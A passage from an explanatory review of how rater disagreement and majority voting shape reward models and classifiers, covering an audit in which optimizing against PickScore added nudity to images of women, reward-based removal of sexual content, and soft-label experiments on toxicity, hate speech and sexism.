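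Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have had two or more replies with majority support, close to the 79% observed. The 79% figure therefore isn't evidence for Chua and colleagues' suggestion that the discarded replies reflect distinct cultural views, although participants' written reasons support it in some cases. Under a stricter rule, where all three people had to accept a reply, 21.5% of the prompts had more than one such reply, compared with about 18% expected by chance.

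Chua and colleagues also argue that choosing one winner distorts which replies seem popular. The first reply won on 57 prompts and the second on 36, although participants accepted the second slightly more often overall. But 44 prompts had no unique winner, so the tie-breaking method could account for much of the first reply's lead.

Their simplest finding, that participants accepted more than one reply 70% of the time, is more useful. A forced choice would have hidden this. The researchers didn't train a reward model, so they can't show how much the lost information would affect a chatbot. If the developer asked about acceptability separately for the love scene, they would learn whether the explicit reply is a second choice or something most people don't want to see.

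### Does this apply to sexual content?

None of these datasets isolates sexual content. The effects of majority voting and β should still apply to it, because the formulas depend only on how people vote, how the developer trains the models, and how often the reference model writes each reply. But the formulas describe cases where the developer leaves the decision to raters. If a written policy forbids explicit scenes, the chatbot may never write one, however the raters split. The reference model also has to be able to write both versions, since no reward can raise a reply's probability from zero.

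The failure to recognize split pairs may not carry over so easily to sexual content. If raters nearly always disagree about explicit love scenes, a reward model could learn to score the two responses in all such comparisons close together, because explicit text is easy to detect. This would be harder if agreement depended on context. Raters might split over a scene for a romance novel but agree that the same scene doesn't belong in a wedding speech. The model would need enough examples of both to learn the difference, and general chatbot datasets may contain very few.

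The votes also have to reflect what raters want. If 40% of raters chose the explicit reply only because they misread the instructions, a reward gap of 0.41 would not accurately measure users' preferences.

Majority voting may be less of a problem for image generators. PickScore learned from individual users' choices instead of panel votes, so there were no minority votes to discard. A low β could still remove the less popular kind of image, and the choices represent only the people who used the web application.

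## Image reward models that add nudity to pictures of women

PickScore had no minority votes to discard, but raising its score can still change pictures in ways many people would object to. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid and colleagues generated photographs of people doing ordinary things, such as eating a pizza or riding a bike, and adjusted them until PickScore rated them higher. The adjustments removed clothes from some of the people, and the effect was much stronger for women than for men.

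### Adjusting the starting noise

An image generator starts from noise, a long list of random numbers, and turns it into a picture that fits the prompt. Different noise might give the person another face, pose or outfit. Abdel Magid and colleagues used a method called ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged and searches for noise that produces a higher-scoring picture:

1. The generator makes a picture from random noise.
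2. The reward model scores the picture.
3. The software calculates how the score would change if each number in the noise were slightly higher or lower.
4. It moves all the numbers a little in the direction that raises the score, and the generator makes a new picture.

The software repeats this 100 times. Each update is:

new noise = old noise + η × gradient of [K + λ × reward]

Here η is the step size, λ is the weight of the reward, and the term K discourages unusual noise. The generator never changes, so it could have produced the final picture from the start if it had been given that noise.

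The researchers used three fast generators (SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and PixArt-α DMD) and five reward models. Three of the reward models, PickScore, ImageReward and HPS (Human Preference Score), learned from people's preferences. The other two were CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches its prompt, and a predictor of aesthetic quality that ignores the prompt.

A typical prompt was "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". The 504 prompts combined two genders, six racial or ethnic groups and 35 activities or settings, and some left out the race, the activity or both. None included a request for nudity. A few settings, such as a beach, could make light clothing more likely, but women and men appeared in the same settings.

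### What PickScore did to women and men

Abdel Magid and colleagues compared each picture before and after the adjustment, using two measures. One was the four-level NSFW classifier, with every level above "neutral" counted as NSFW. The other was skin exposure:

skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothes + hair)

The areas are in pixels. If a person takes up 10,000 pixels, of which 1,500 are body skin, skin exposure is 15%. If the adjustment replaces a long-sleeved shirt with a tank top and body skin grows to 3,000 pixels, skin exposure rises to 30%. The face doesn't count as exposed skin because otherwise a close-up portrait would get a high score.

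According to the paper, PickScore increased the NSFW rate by an average of 19% for women and 7% for men. These are percentage points, because the researchers score each picture 1 if it is NSFW and 0 if it isn't, then subtract the score before the adjustment from the score after it. The average is therefore the difference between two rates. If 5% of the pictures of women had been NSFW before the adjustment, 24% would have been NSFW after it. A relative increase of 19% would have raised the rate only to about 6%.

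PickScore with PixArt-α DMD had the largest increase of any combination of reward model and generator, at 25 points. Skin exposure also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men under PickScore. The paper's examples include undressing, sexualized poses and nudity.

PickScore increased both measures more than any other reward model did. ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor produced similar gender gaps in the NSFW rate with SD-Turbo. The researchers show the remaining results in a chart, without giving the numbers in the text.

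Some of the gap between women and men could come from the classifier. Other NSFW classifiers flag women more readily than men. If this one does too, it would switch more pictures of women than of men from "neutral" to NSFW, even when both lose the same amount of clothing. The before-and-after comparison removes false alarms that were there from the start, but it doesn't correct for this difference in sensitivity. The skin measure doesn't depend on the classifier and shows a gap of similar size, so the classifier probably isn't the whole explanation.

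The classifier also has its own standard of what is NSFW. Its developer, Freepik, trained it on 100,000 images with synthetic labels, so its standard may not match that of any group of people. Abdel Magid and colleagues call the concept of NSFW "inherently ambiguous and culturally contingent". They are concerned that women are affected more, and say that they don't consider visible skin bad in itself. The 19-point figure depends on where Freepik's classifier separates "neutral" from "low", so a stricter or looser classifier could have given a different number.

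### A baseline without human preferences

Changing the noise to raise a score might alter someone's clothes even if the score has nothing to do with people. To check this, Abdel Magid and colleagues ran the same method with a baseline, Incompression, which measures only how much fine detail a picture has. PickScore increased the NSFW rate more than the baseline did, but they don't give the baseline's figure in the text either, so it is hard to tell how many of the 19 points would have appeared anyway.

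The baseline may not be neutral about clothing. The main paper describes it as rewarding fine detail, but the formula in the supplement rewards pictures with less detail. Bare skin is usually smoother than a knitted sweater, so a score that rewards smoothness could favor skin and make PickScore's extra effect look too small, while a score that rewards detail could favor patterned clothes and make it look too large. According to the supplement, even this baseline could be biased toward certain visual features.

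### Who chose the pictures

The three preference-based reward models learned from quite different people and tasks.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) describe the web application behind PickScore in *Pick-a-Pic*. They recruited users on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Users could choose one of two pictures or declare a tie. If they chose one, the application replaced the other with a new picture, and they chose again.

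If someone prefers a revealing picture and keeps it for ten rounds, the dataset gains ten choices in its favor, all reflecting one person's taste. The training data contained 583,747 comparisons from 4,375 users, an average of about 133 each. The application at first limited each user to 1,000 interactions, so one frequent user could have as much influence as many occasional users combined.

Kirstain and colleagues tried to keep sexual content out of their dataset by blocking prompts that contained certain phrases and banning users who generated NSFW pictures. They acknowledge that some NSFW prompts and pictures remained and could bias the data.

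To build ImageReward, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked with a professional labeling company. Before ranking the pictures for each prompt, raters ticked boxes for problems such as sexual content. Their instructions called pornographic images harmful and said that a less toxic picture should usually outrank one that matched the prompt better.

The instructions also told raters to allow nudity if the prompt called for an artistic creation, but to treat it as a violation if the picture showed real people. In the question that prompted this rule, bare breasts are described as common in sculptures and paintings but generally considered inappropriate, "especially in the Chinese cultural environment". Part of the ImageReward raters' job was therefore to enforce a rule that reflects a particular culture.

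For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors, 32 of them women, to rank pictures by preference. Wu and colleagues say this preference could depend on visual appeal and on how well a picture matched the prompt. Many of the prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection that also supplied ImageReward's prompts. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the DiffusionDB prompts as clear sentences, which also greatly reduced the number with high NSFW scores.

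| | PickScore | ImageReward | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Volunteers from social media | Raters from a labeling company | Contractors |
| Prompts | Written by the users | Written by users of another generator | Rewritten by ChatGPT, plus photo captions |
| Task | Choose between two pictures | Rate, mark problems, then rank | Rank |
| Comparisons | 583,747 | 136,892 | 645,090 |
| Model it was built on | CLIP | BLIP | CLIP |

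ImageReward added less nudity than PickScore, as would be expected if written rules against sexual content kept nudity down. But the two models also differ in every other row of the table, so the audit can't establish that the rules caused the difference.

### Scores for deliberately sexual prompts

In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) compared ImageReward with HPS v2.1, a later version of HPS, on pictures meant to be sexual. They used a language model to rewrite news captions as sexually explicit prompts, then gave both the captions and the new prompts to five image generators. People then judged a sample of the pictures.

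| Generator | ImageReward: captions | ImageReward: sexual prompts | HPS v2.1: captions | HPS v2.1: sexual prompts | Judged sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbsoluteReality | 0.45 | 0.02 | 26.17 | 27.79 | 54% |
| Juggernaut-XL | 0.64 | 0.27 | 26.26 | 27.63 | 50% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.43 | 0.12 | 25.70 | 28.15 | 66% |
| SD 3.5 Large | 0.65 | 0.40 | 26.28 | 28.07 | 36% |
| SDXL | 0.20 | −0.04 | 24.54 | 25.66 | 32% |

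The last column shows the share of pictures from the sexual prompts that people judged at least mildly sexual. The two reward models use different scales, so only changes within each model are meaningful.

For all five generators, ImageReward's scores fell and HPS v2.1's rose. ImageReward's raters may have taught it to penalize sexual content, but Giakoumoglou and colleagues point out that sexual pictures may be harder to generate. Only 47.6% of the pictures from sexual prompts were judged sexual. A fully clothed person is a poor match for an explicit prompt, so ImageReward could instead be penalizing the mismatch.

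A rough comparison of the generators fits a penalty for sexual content better than mismatch as the main cause of the fall in ImageReward's scores. SDXL and SD 3.5 Large produced the fewest sexual pictures and had the smallest falls, about 0.25. If mismatch were the main cause, they should have had the largest. AbsoluteReality produced more sexual pictures and had the largest fall, 0.43. But five generators are too few to settle the question, and FLUX.1-dev, which produced the most sexual pictures, had only a middling fall.

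ImageReward's raters were told that both sexual and violent images are harmful, but the model scored gore higher than the captions with every generator. If the instructions lowered the scores for sexual pictures, they didn't do the same for violent ones. Perhaps raters took the rule about sex more seriously, or saw too few violent pictures for the model to learn from.

HPS v2.1's higher scores aren't good evidence that it favors nudity either. Its average scores also rose for gore, stereotypes and self-harm, and in nearly every case for hate speech. The rewritten prompts describe a single vivid scene, which may be easier to illustrate than a news caption.

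The eight people who judged the pictures agreed closely about sexual content, with a kappa of 0.85. All were Greek, and many of the pictures were probably clear cases, either explicit or not sexual at all. Their agreement is weak evidence that people would agree about the milder changes in the audit, such as a smaller top. PickScore wasn't part of this study, so its scores for sexual prompts can't be compared with those of the other two models.

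### Whether disagreement played a part

Disagreement could explain the audit's results. Suppose users see two equally good pictures of a woman on a bike, one in a T-shirt and one in a bikini top, and 60% choose the bikini top. As with the love scene, that majority gives a lead of about 0.41. ReNO changes an image in whatever direction raises its score, so even this small lead could push many pictures toward the bikini top.

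Nobody can check this against PickScore's training data, because it doesn't show what anyone else would have chosen from the same two pictures. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to judge pairs from the test set, and their answers matched the users' choices with a score of 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing. But these raters didn't know what the users had in mind, and the paper doesn't break the result down by sexual content.

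The data record which choices came from the same user. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses this information to train personalized reward models for the 631 users with the most comparisons. Researchers could also use it to estimate how much each user favored exposed skin across many pairs. That could show whether the preference was widespread or came from a few very active users, but not how people would have split over any particular pair.

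The other datasets have more overlap between raters, but not where it would help most. Wu and colleagues had one contractor rank each group of pictures in the training data and ten rank each group in the test data. Agreement in the test data ranged from about 62% to 93%, depending on which two generators made the pictures, and was lower when their quality was similar. Clothing is most likely to decide a comparison when two pictures are otherwise equally good, so people could disagree most on those comparisons.

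For ImageReward, two raters agreed on about 65% of comparisons. Xu and colleagues had already turned away applicants whose answers differed too much from those of the researchers and other raters. This screening may have removed people with different standards as well as careless ones.

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, collected much more of the information that PickScore lacks, with between 9 and 19 people judging each pair. They then left most of the disagreement out of training by keeping only pairs with a "confidence level" above 95%. If this means the share of raters who agreed, a single dissenter was enough to exclude a pair, since 18 out of 19 is 94.7%. Elsewhere, the paper gives the threshold as 90%. Either threshold would have excluded a pair that split raters 60% to 40% over a swimsuit.

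### Other explanations for PickScore's results

PickScore could have learned to give nudity higher scores even if its raters all agreed. Some users probably got past the filters and asked for nude pictures of women. They would choose the picture that showed nudity, and most other people would agree that it matched the prompt better. This would become a problem if PickScore also gave nudity higher scores when the prompt didn't ask for it, such as a prompt about a bicycle.

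The application's users may also have had unusual tastes. Kirstain and colleagues recruited people who wanted to generate pictures, and they don't report the users' ages or genders.

CLIP is another possible source, since PickScore was built on it. But in the audit, plain CLIP and HPS, which was also built on CLIP, both increased nudity less than PickScore did, so something in PickScore's own training data probably contributed. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers weighted each score differently (λ was 0.05 for PickScore and 0.01 for CLIP), and the method may simply have optimized PickScore more strongly.

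The generators also matter because ReNO can only bring out what they can draw. If a generator's pictures of women often combine revealing clothes with good lighting and sharp detail, searching for better lighting could also produce more revealing clothes. The audit didn't test this by scoring matched pictures of the same woman in different clothes. It did score matched pictures of women and men, and prompts with words such as "seductive" and "exotic" produced some of the largest gender differences.

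A fairly simple experiment could separate several of these explanations. Researchers could show a varied panel the audit's pictures from before and after the adjustment, and ask which version better fits the prompt and which they prefer. If about 60% preferred the more revealing version, PickScore would be turning a divided opinion into a consistent change. If 90% preferred it, the score would reflect a common taste, even if the result is unwelcome. If most preferred the original, PickScore would be wrong about this panel's preferences, and the users, the leftover NSFW prompts or the underlying models would be more likely causes of the added nudity.

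### A reward for removing sexual content

Developers can also use a reward to make pictures less sexual. Xing, Saha and colleagues at Google and two universities did this in *Focus-N-Fix* (2025) with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older open generator that often produces sexual pictures from neutral prompts. They call a picture over-sexualized if it is much more sexual than its prompt implies. In one of their examples, the prompt "A statue of a mermaid" produced nude female torsos.

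Their reward is the output of a classifier for explicit content, multiplied by −1. Training on this reward alone can change the whole picture, so they added a penalty:

objective = reward − β × change outside the problem area

The method finds the problem area by calculating which parts of the original picture most affect the classifier's output. The generator can then change a bare torso fairly freely, but loses reward for changing the background. Unlike ReNO, the method retrains the generator, so later pictures need no adjustment.

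Xing and colleagues trained the generator on about 50,000 neutral prompts that tended to produce sexual pictures. They then tested it on 100 prompts for which the original generator had produced over-sexualized pictures. For each prompt, 11 raters compared the old and new pictures. The raters judged the new picture safer for 69% of the prompts and less safe for 1%. Without the penalty for changes elsewhere, those figures were 59% and 11%. The penalty also reduced the share of pictures that became less accurate or gained visual errors from 52% to 26%.

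The classifier sets the standard. Xing and colleagues say what kind of model the classifier is, but not who labeled its training images or what rules the labelers followed. The 11 raters judged the results afterward and had no influence on the reward. The percentages also don't show most of the raters' disagreement, because a margin of three votes, such as 7 to 4, was enough to count a picture as better.

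The classifier also measures how explicit a picture is, not whether the prompt called for it. The training reflects the definition of over-sexualization only in its choice of neutral prompts. A generator trained this way might cover up a nude figure that an artist asked for, and a test on neutral prompts wouldn't reveal this. And if the classifier flags women more readily than men, as several others do, the training would cover up women more than men. Xing and colleagues don't report separate results for women and men.

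Whether a bare-breasted mermaid statue is acceptable depends on whose standard the developer chooses. ImageReward's instructions would probably allow it because the prompt asks for a work of art, but Focus-N-Fix treats it as a mistake to correct.

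## Five ways of combining ratings, compared by fine-tuning

None of the image studies trained the same model twice, once on every rater's answer and once on majority votes, so they can't show how much that choice matters. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with chatbots. They tested five ways of combining ratings of how toxic a response was. "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or threatening language, or attacks on a cultural, racial or gender group.

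Several newer experiments study sexism, which, like toxicity, is related to sexual content but distinct from it. A comment that women belong at home is sexist but not sexual, and a love scene between two consenting adults can be explicit without being sexist or toxic.

### From ratings to fine-tuned chatbots

Ali and colleagues had an uncensored open model answer gender-related prompts, sometimes playing an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 of the responses. Each person rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Of the 27,375 ratings, 5,475 were for toxicity, about three per response.

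Raters gave different answers in 85.3% of cases. This figure treats "agree" and "strongly agree" as different answers, so it overstates how often raters held opposite views.

The researchers used the ratings to fine-tune seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one.

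GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the chatbots' new responses from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). The table shows the average fall in toxicity across the seven models. It also shows what each method would keep if three people rated their agreement that a response is toxic as 2, 2 and 5, where 5 means "strongly agree".

| Method | What it keeps | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 2, 2 and 5 | 0.242 |
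| Average, rounded | 3 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 2 | 0.158 |
| One rating at random | 2 or 5 | 0.146 |
| Full consensus only | Nothing | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues report that keeping all ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did (0.242/0.158 ≈ 1.53). Toxicity fell by 0.242 points with all ratings and by 0.158 with majority votes, a difference of 0.084 on the toxicity scale. If the original models had scored 0.5, they would have ended at 0.258 with all ratings and 0.342 with majority votes.

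### More data or minority opinions?

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. But the five methods used different amounts of data. Keeping every rating provided 5,475 toxicity ratings, while averaging, majority voting and random selection each produced one label for each of the 1,761 responses. If the 85.3% figure applies to toxicity, full consensus left only about 260 responses. The researchers equalized the number of ratings when they compared groups of raters, but they don't describe doing so here.

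The result for random selection suggests that the amount of data mattered a lot. If one rater in three finds a response toxic, a random draw picks that rater's answer a third of the time, so minority opinions make up the same share of the labels, on average, as when every rating is kept. Yet random selection reduced toxicity by 0.096 less than keeping every rating did, a slightly bigger shortfall than majority voting's 0.084.

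Majority voting may have done about as well as random selection because the two were often the same. Three raters choosing among five answers can easily give three different ones, and the researchers broke such ties at random.

Averaging also gave one label per response, but it did almost as well as keeping every rating, which makes it less likely that the number of training examples was what mattered. An average hides disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 produce the same label as two ratings of 3. But in both methods every rating affects the result, including how strongly each person felt. In the table's example, the 5 raises the average from 2 to 3 but has no effect on the majority vote.

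Averaging may also have reduced noise in the training pairs. Each person rated five responses drawn at random, so the two responses in a pair would usually have been rated by different people. A nasty response rated by a lenient person could rank above a mild one rated by a strict person. This is less likely when each score averages three people's ratings.

The consensus result is the hardest to interpret. If both responses in a pair needed unanimous ratings, and every response was equally likely to get them, only about 2% of possible pairs would have survived (0.147 × 0.147). Toxicity may have fallen only slightly because the models had very little data to learn from.

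*RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026) includes the kind of control that this comparison lacks. The researchers trained GPT-4o with DPO to label posts as sexist or not, using the majority label as the preferred answer and the opposite label as the rejected one. The posts came from EXIST, a series of competitions on detecting sexism, and each had labels from six raters. They ranked the posts mainly by how much the raters agreed, then trained GPT-4o on different subsets. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

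| Training posts | Number | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 0.724 |
| Three-to-three splits only | 665 | 0.653 |
| Mostly unanimous | 554 | 0.800 |
| Top-ranked half | 2,768 | 0.819 |
| Random half | 2,768 | 0.814 |
| All | 5,536 | 0.821 |

The model trained on the half of the posts with the highest agreement did slightly better, at most, than one trained on a random half, and chance could explain any difference. Choosing posts for high agreement therefore had little effect once the training sets were the same size. Training only on evenly split posts made the model worse than it was before fine-tuning, which makes sense because a three-to-three vote has no majority label to learn.

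These results also suggest that a small, mostly unanimous training set can work well, since 554 posts gave most of the improvement. But GPT-4o only had to answer yes or no, and it was already fairly good at the task. Ali and colleagues were trying to change the way much smaller models write, which may take more data.

A fairer version of the experiment could repeat each majority label once for every rater. Majority voting would then have as many training examples as keeping every rating, without any extra information. If the gap between the two methods remained, it would be much better evidence that the discarded ratings mattered.

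### Scale length and rater gender

Ali and colleagues also tested shorter scales while keeping every rater's answer. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two, so the reduction was 22% larger with five points than with two. Raters used only the five-point scale, and the researchers converted their answers to the shorter ones. The two-point version also had less data because it left out "neutral" answers.

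The experiment still supports the idea that graded ratings help, but they can't be the whole explanation, because two-point ratings from every rater reduced toxicity more than five-point majority votes did. A developer collecting opinions about suggestive images might therefore lose more by discarding raters' answers than by asking a yes-or-no question.

The raters' gender had a smaller effect. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating (odds ratio 0.82). Ali and colleagues describe this as men rating responses 18% less toxic, but an odds ratio doesn't measure the difference in average ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 points less toxic than models trained on the same number of men's ratings.

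Women also tended to give higher harm scores than men in the DIVE study. But as in DIVE, a rater's gender is a weak predictor of any particular answer. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.38 within each gender, so replacing one group with the other would leave most of the disagreement in place.

### Lower toxicity and calibration

The experiment measured toxicity, not how well the models represented their raters. A chatbot that answered every prompt with the same polite refusal would have very low toxicity, even if most raters preferred a fuller answer.

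The scorer, GPT-4o-mini, also applied its own standard of toxicity. Its prompt described it as a "fairness and safety researcher". Two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on 50 responses, which is reasonable evidence that it could recognize toxicity as experts see it. But the original raters disagreed about toxicity, and a single score can't show which of them a response would satisfy.

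Ali and colleagues could have tested calibration, even without a separate reward model. DPO treats the change in a response's log probability as its reward:

reward = ln(probability after training / probability before training)

As in the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' rewards determines the predicted share of raters who prefer each one. Suppose training makes a polite response three times as likely and leaves the probability of a rude one unchanged. The difference between their rewards is then ln 3, which implies that 75% of raters would prefer the polite response. A calibration test would compare this prediction with the choices of new raters.

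In theory, majority voting exaggerates the gap between two responses, and a larger gap might have produced a larger fall in toxicity. The results therefore don't show which method best matched how the raters actually split.

### Soft labels and one output per rater

Classifiers allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare a classifier's probabilities with the shares of raters who chose each label. If two of three raters call a comment sexist, training on the soft label of 2/3 gives the same average penalty as training on the three votes separately. For a classifier, using soft labels is therefore nearly the same as keeping every vote.

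A model with one output per rater keeps track of who disagreed, while a soft label records only how many did. The outputs share most of the network, but each has its own final layer that learns only from one rater's labels. If one rater regularly calls bikini photographs suggestive and two others don't, the model can learn to predict how each of them labels such images. However, it needs many labels from each rater and has no output for a new one.

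Early work on both methods was more encouraging than newer results. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) cites 2021 work by Fornaciari and colleagues, who suggested that soft labels would help most with ambiguous items. In 2022, Davani and colleagues reported that models with one output per rater could recover minority views that majority voting loses.

### Errors on disputed hate speech

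*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested both methods on HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowd workers had labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half of the training posts. The researchers trained three versions of BERT, an older language model often used for classification. They measured each version's accuracy against the majority label and its confidence when it misclassified posts on which raters were split between "hate speech" and "offensive".

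| Training method | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.710 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.648 |
| One output per rater | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.495 |

All three versions made more than twice as many errors on disputed posts as on undisputed ones. Some of those errors are unavoidable because a two-to-one majority label contradicts one of the three raters. A randomly chosen rater scored the same way would have been marked wrong on a third of the disputed posts.

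Soft labels made almost no difference to accuracy, but accuracy was measured against the majority label, so a model that predicted a two-to-one split would score no higher for it. The alternatives, particularly one output per rater, were less confident in their mistakes, which counts in their favor. This doesn't prove they were calibrated, because a model that was less confident about everything would also be less confident when wrong.

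The test was also poorly suited to the version with one output per rater, because that version averaged the outputs for 106 raters, while the correct answer came from the three people who had labeled the post. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can also hide minority views that the individual outputs have learned.

They found some evidence that the raters weren't just careless. HateXplain's raters highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs where one rater chose "hate speech" and the other chose "offensive", at least half of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both. Many raters seem to have noticed the same words but disagreed about whether they amounted to hate speech.

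Muhumuza and colleagues propose replacing the two labels with a graded scale of harm, which they expect to reduce disagreement. In HateBR, however, raters agreed less about how offensive a comment was than about whether it was offensive. A graded scale may still be worth using if the extra information helps training, as it seems to have done for Ali and colleagues.

### Disputed comments about women in Arabic

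Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labeled all the comments in that dialect as sexist or not, and they disagreed on 34% of them.

The raters had quite different thresholds. One Moroccan rater called 33% of the comments sexist and another 55%. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the difference, because the nine raters averaged 98% on clear test cases and gave the same answer 93% of the time when they saw a comment again.

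Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models on majority labels and also tested GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, without fine-tuning it. These models were wrong on 30% to 45% of the disputed comments and 9% to 23% of the unanimous ones, with the majority label again treated as the correct answer. GPT-5.6 Terra often mistook religious advice about modest clothing for sexism, even when all three raters had agreed that it wasn't sexist.

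The researchers then retrained the two Arabic models with soft labels and with one output per rater. When they combined the dialects, the predicted share of "sexist" votes was off by an average of 25 percentage points with majority labels, 23 with soft labels and 22 with one output per rater. Accuracy on the majority label hardly changed. The predicted shares improved only slightly, and most of the separate comparisons were too uncertain to rule out chance.

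Soft labels mostly brought predictions closer to the raters' votes on disputed comments but further from them on unanimous ones. For example, if a classifier lowers its probability from 0.95 to 0.85 on every comment it considers sexist, its error falls from 28 percentage points to 18 when two of three raters called the comment sexist, but rises from 5 to 15 when all three did. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained a reward model on every vote. The model was moderately confident in its preferred answer whether raters agreed or split.

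None of the models could reliably tell which comments people would disagree about. On a measure where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, the best result was 0.67. A simple model based on word counts scored about 0.6. Giving the model a separate output for each rater didn't consistently help, even though it was predicting the answers of the same three people who had labeled the comments.

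### Soft labels in the EXIST competitions

The EXIST competitions test whether a system can predict both the raters' most common answer and their disagreement. *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) describes hard evaluation, which compares a system's answer with the majority label, and soft evaluation, which compares its probabilities with the shares of raters who chose each label.

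Hard evaluation leaves out items without a majority label, which are among the most disputed. In the 2026 competition, six raters judged whether each meme was sexist and, if so, whether its creator was endorsing or criticizing sexism. For this combined question, 835 of the 3,984 training memes (21%) had no majority label.

Munisamy, Raguveer and Kuila (2026), in *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026*, compared training methods on this task, using only the text in the memes:

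| Trained on | Soft score | Hard score (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.142 | 0.348 |
| Soft labels | 0.312 | 0.294 |
| Both | 0.315 | 0.354 |

Training on soft labels more than doubled the soft score but lowered the hard score, while training on both kinds of label did well on both scores. The comparison comes from one set of 598 memes. The majority-label version was at a disadvantage on the soft score because it couldn't learn from memes without a majority label and because it gave extra weight to the rarest category, which can distort a model's probabilities.

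The probabilities from the combined version were also too evenly spread. When Munisamy and colleagues made them more extreme after training, the soft score rose slightly and the calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.118. Developers who use soft labels may therefore need to check whether their models are underconfident as well as overconfident.

Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, trained a system on the pictures and text of memes, using soft labels. It came first in the soft evaluation for sorting memes into types of sexism, but eighth in the hard evaluation. The researchers turned its probabilities into yes-or-no answers with a fixed cutoff of 0.5, so a different cutoff might have improved its hard-evaluation result.

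This task comes closest to sexual content. One of its five categories is objectification, which includes the hypersexualization of women's bodies, and another covers sexual insinuations, harassment and assault. The winning system's normalized soft score was only 0.35, where a perfect match would score 1. The score combines all five categories, so it doesn't show how well the system predicted disagreement about objectification.

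## Reward models that predict a spread of opinion or a chosen panel

An ordinary reward model gives each image a single score, so it can't show that 60% of raters accept an image and 40% reject it, as a classifier trained on soft labels can. Some researchers train reward models to predict the spread of raters' scores. Others train them to predict how particular people or groups would answer, and let the developer choose whose answers count.

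### Bell curves, categories and separate peaks

Suppose raters score a swimwear photograph from 1 to 5 for acceptability. Sixty percent accept it and give it a 4, and 40% reject it and give it a 2, so the average is 3.2.

A mean-and-variance model outputs an average m and a width s (the standard deviation) for each image, and treats the scores as a bell curve. For the swimwear photograph, m is 3.2 and s is 0.98. The model predicts votes between two images from both numbers:

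P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ turns any number into a probability, much like the logistic function. If everyone gives a plain portrait a 3, the model predicts that Φ(0.2/0.98), or 58%, of raters will prefer the swimwear photograph. The true figure is 60%, so the bell curve gives a close estimate here.

It does badly at showing why raters disagree. These two sets of scores have the same average and the same width:

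| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed camps | 0% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| General uncertainty | 4% | 20% | 36% | 32% | 8% |

A mean-and-variance model has to give the same output for both rows. Its bell curve places about 38% of raters between 2.5 and 3.5, which is roughly right for the second row, but no raters in the first row are in that range. The difference could matter to a developer, because two camps might be a reason to give users a setting, while general uncertainty might mean that the question was unclear.

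A categorical model outputs a probability for each score, so it can reproduce either row. To compare images A and B, it adds the probabilities of all the score combinations in which A scores higher, plus half the probability of a tie.

A diffusion reward model can also represent two camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* describes one for chatbot replies, which works like an image generator but produces scores. A language model first converts the prompt and reply into a list of numbers. A small network then starts from random noise and, guided by that list, removes the noise step by step until a score is left. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores. For the swimwear photograph, a perfect version would produce about 19 scores near 4 and 13 near 2. *Diffusion Reward Models* criticizes categorical models because their categories limit how finely they can describe a spread, but this limit matters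 little on a five-point scale.

None of these spreads shows which raters hold which opinion. If a second swimwear photograph also splits raters 60% to 40%, the same people probably accept both. A model that treats the two spreads as independent would predict that 24% of raters score the first photograph higher and another 24% score the second higher, even though every rater might score the two the same.

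### Ordinary training as a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proposed the mean-and-variance and categorical versions for data consisting only of comparisons. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' answers but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the rater is or how they understood the instructions.

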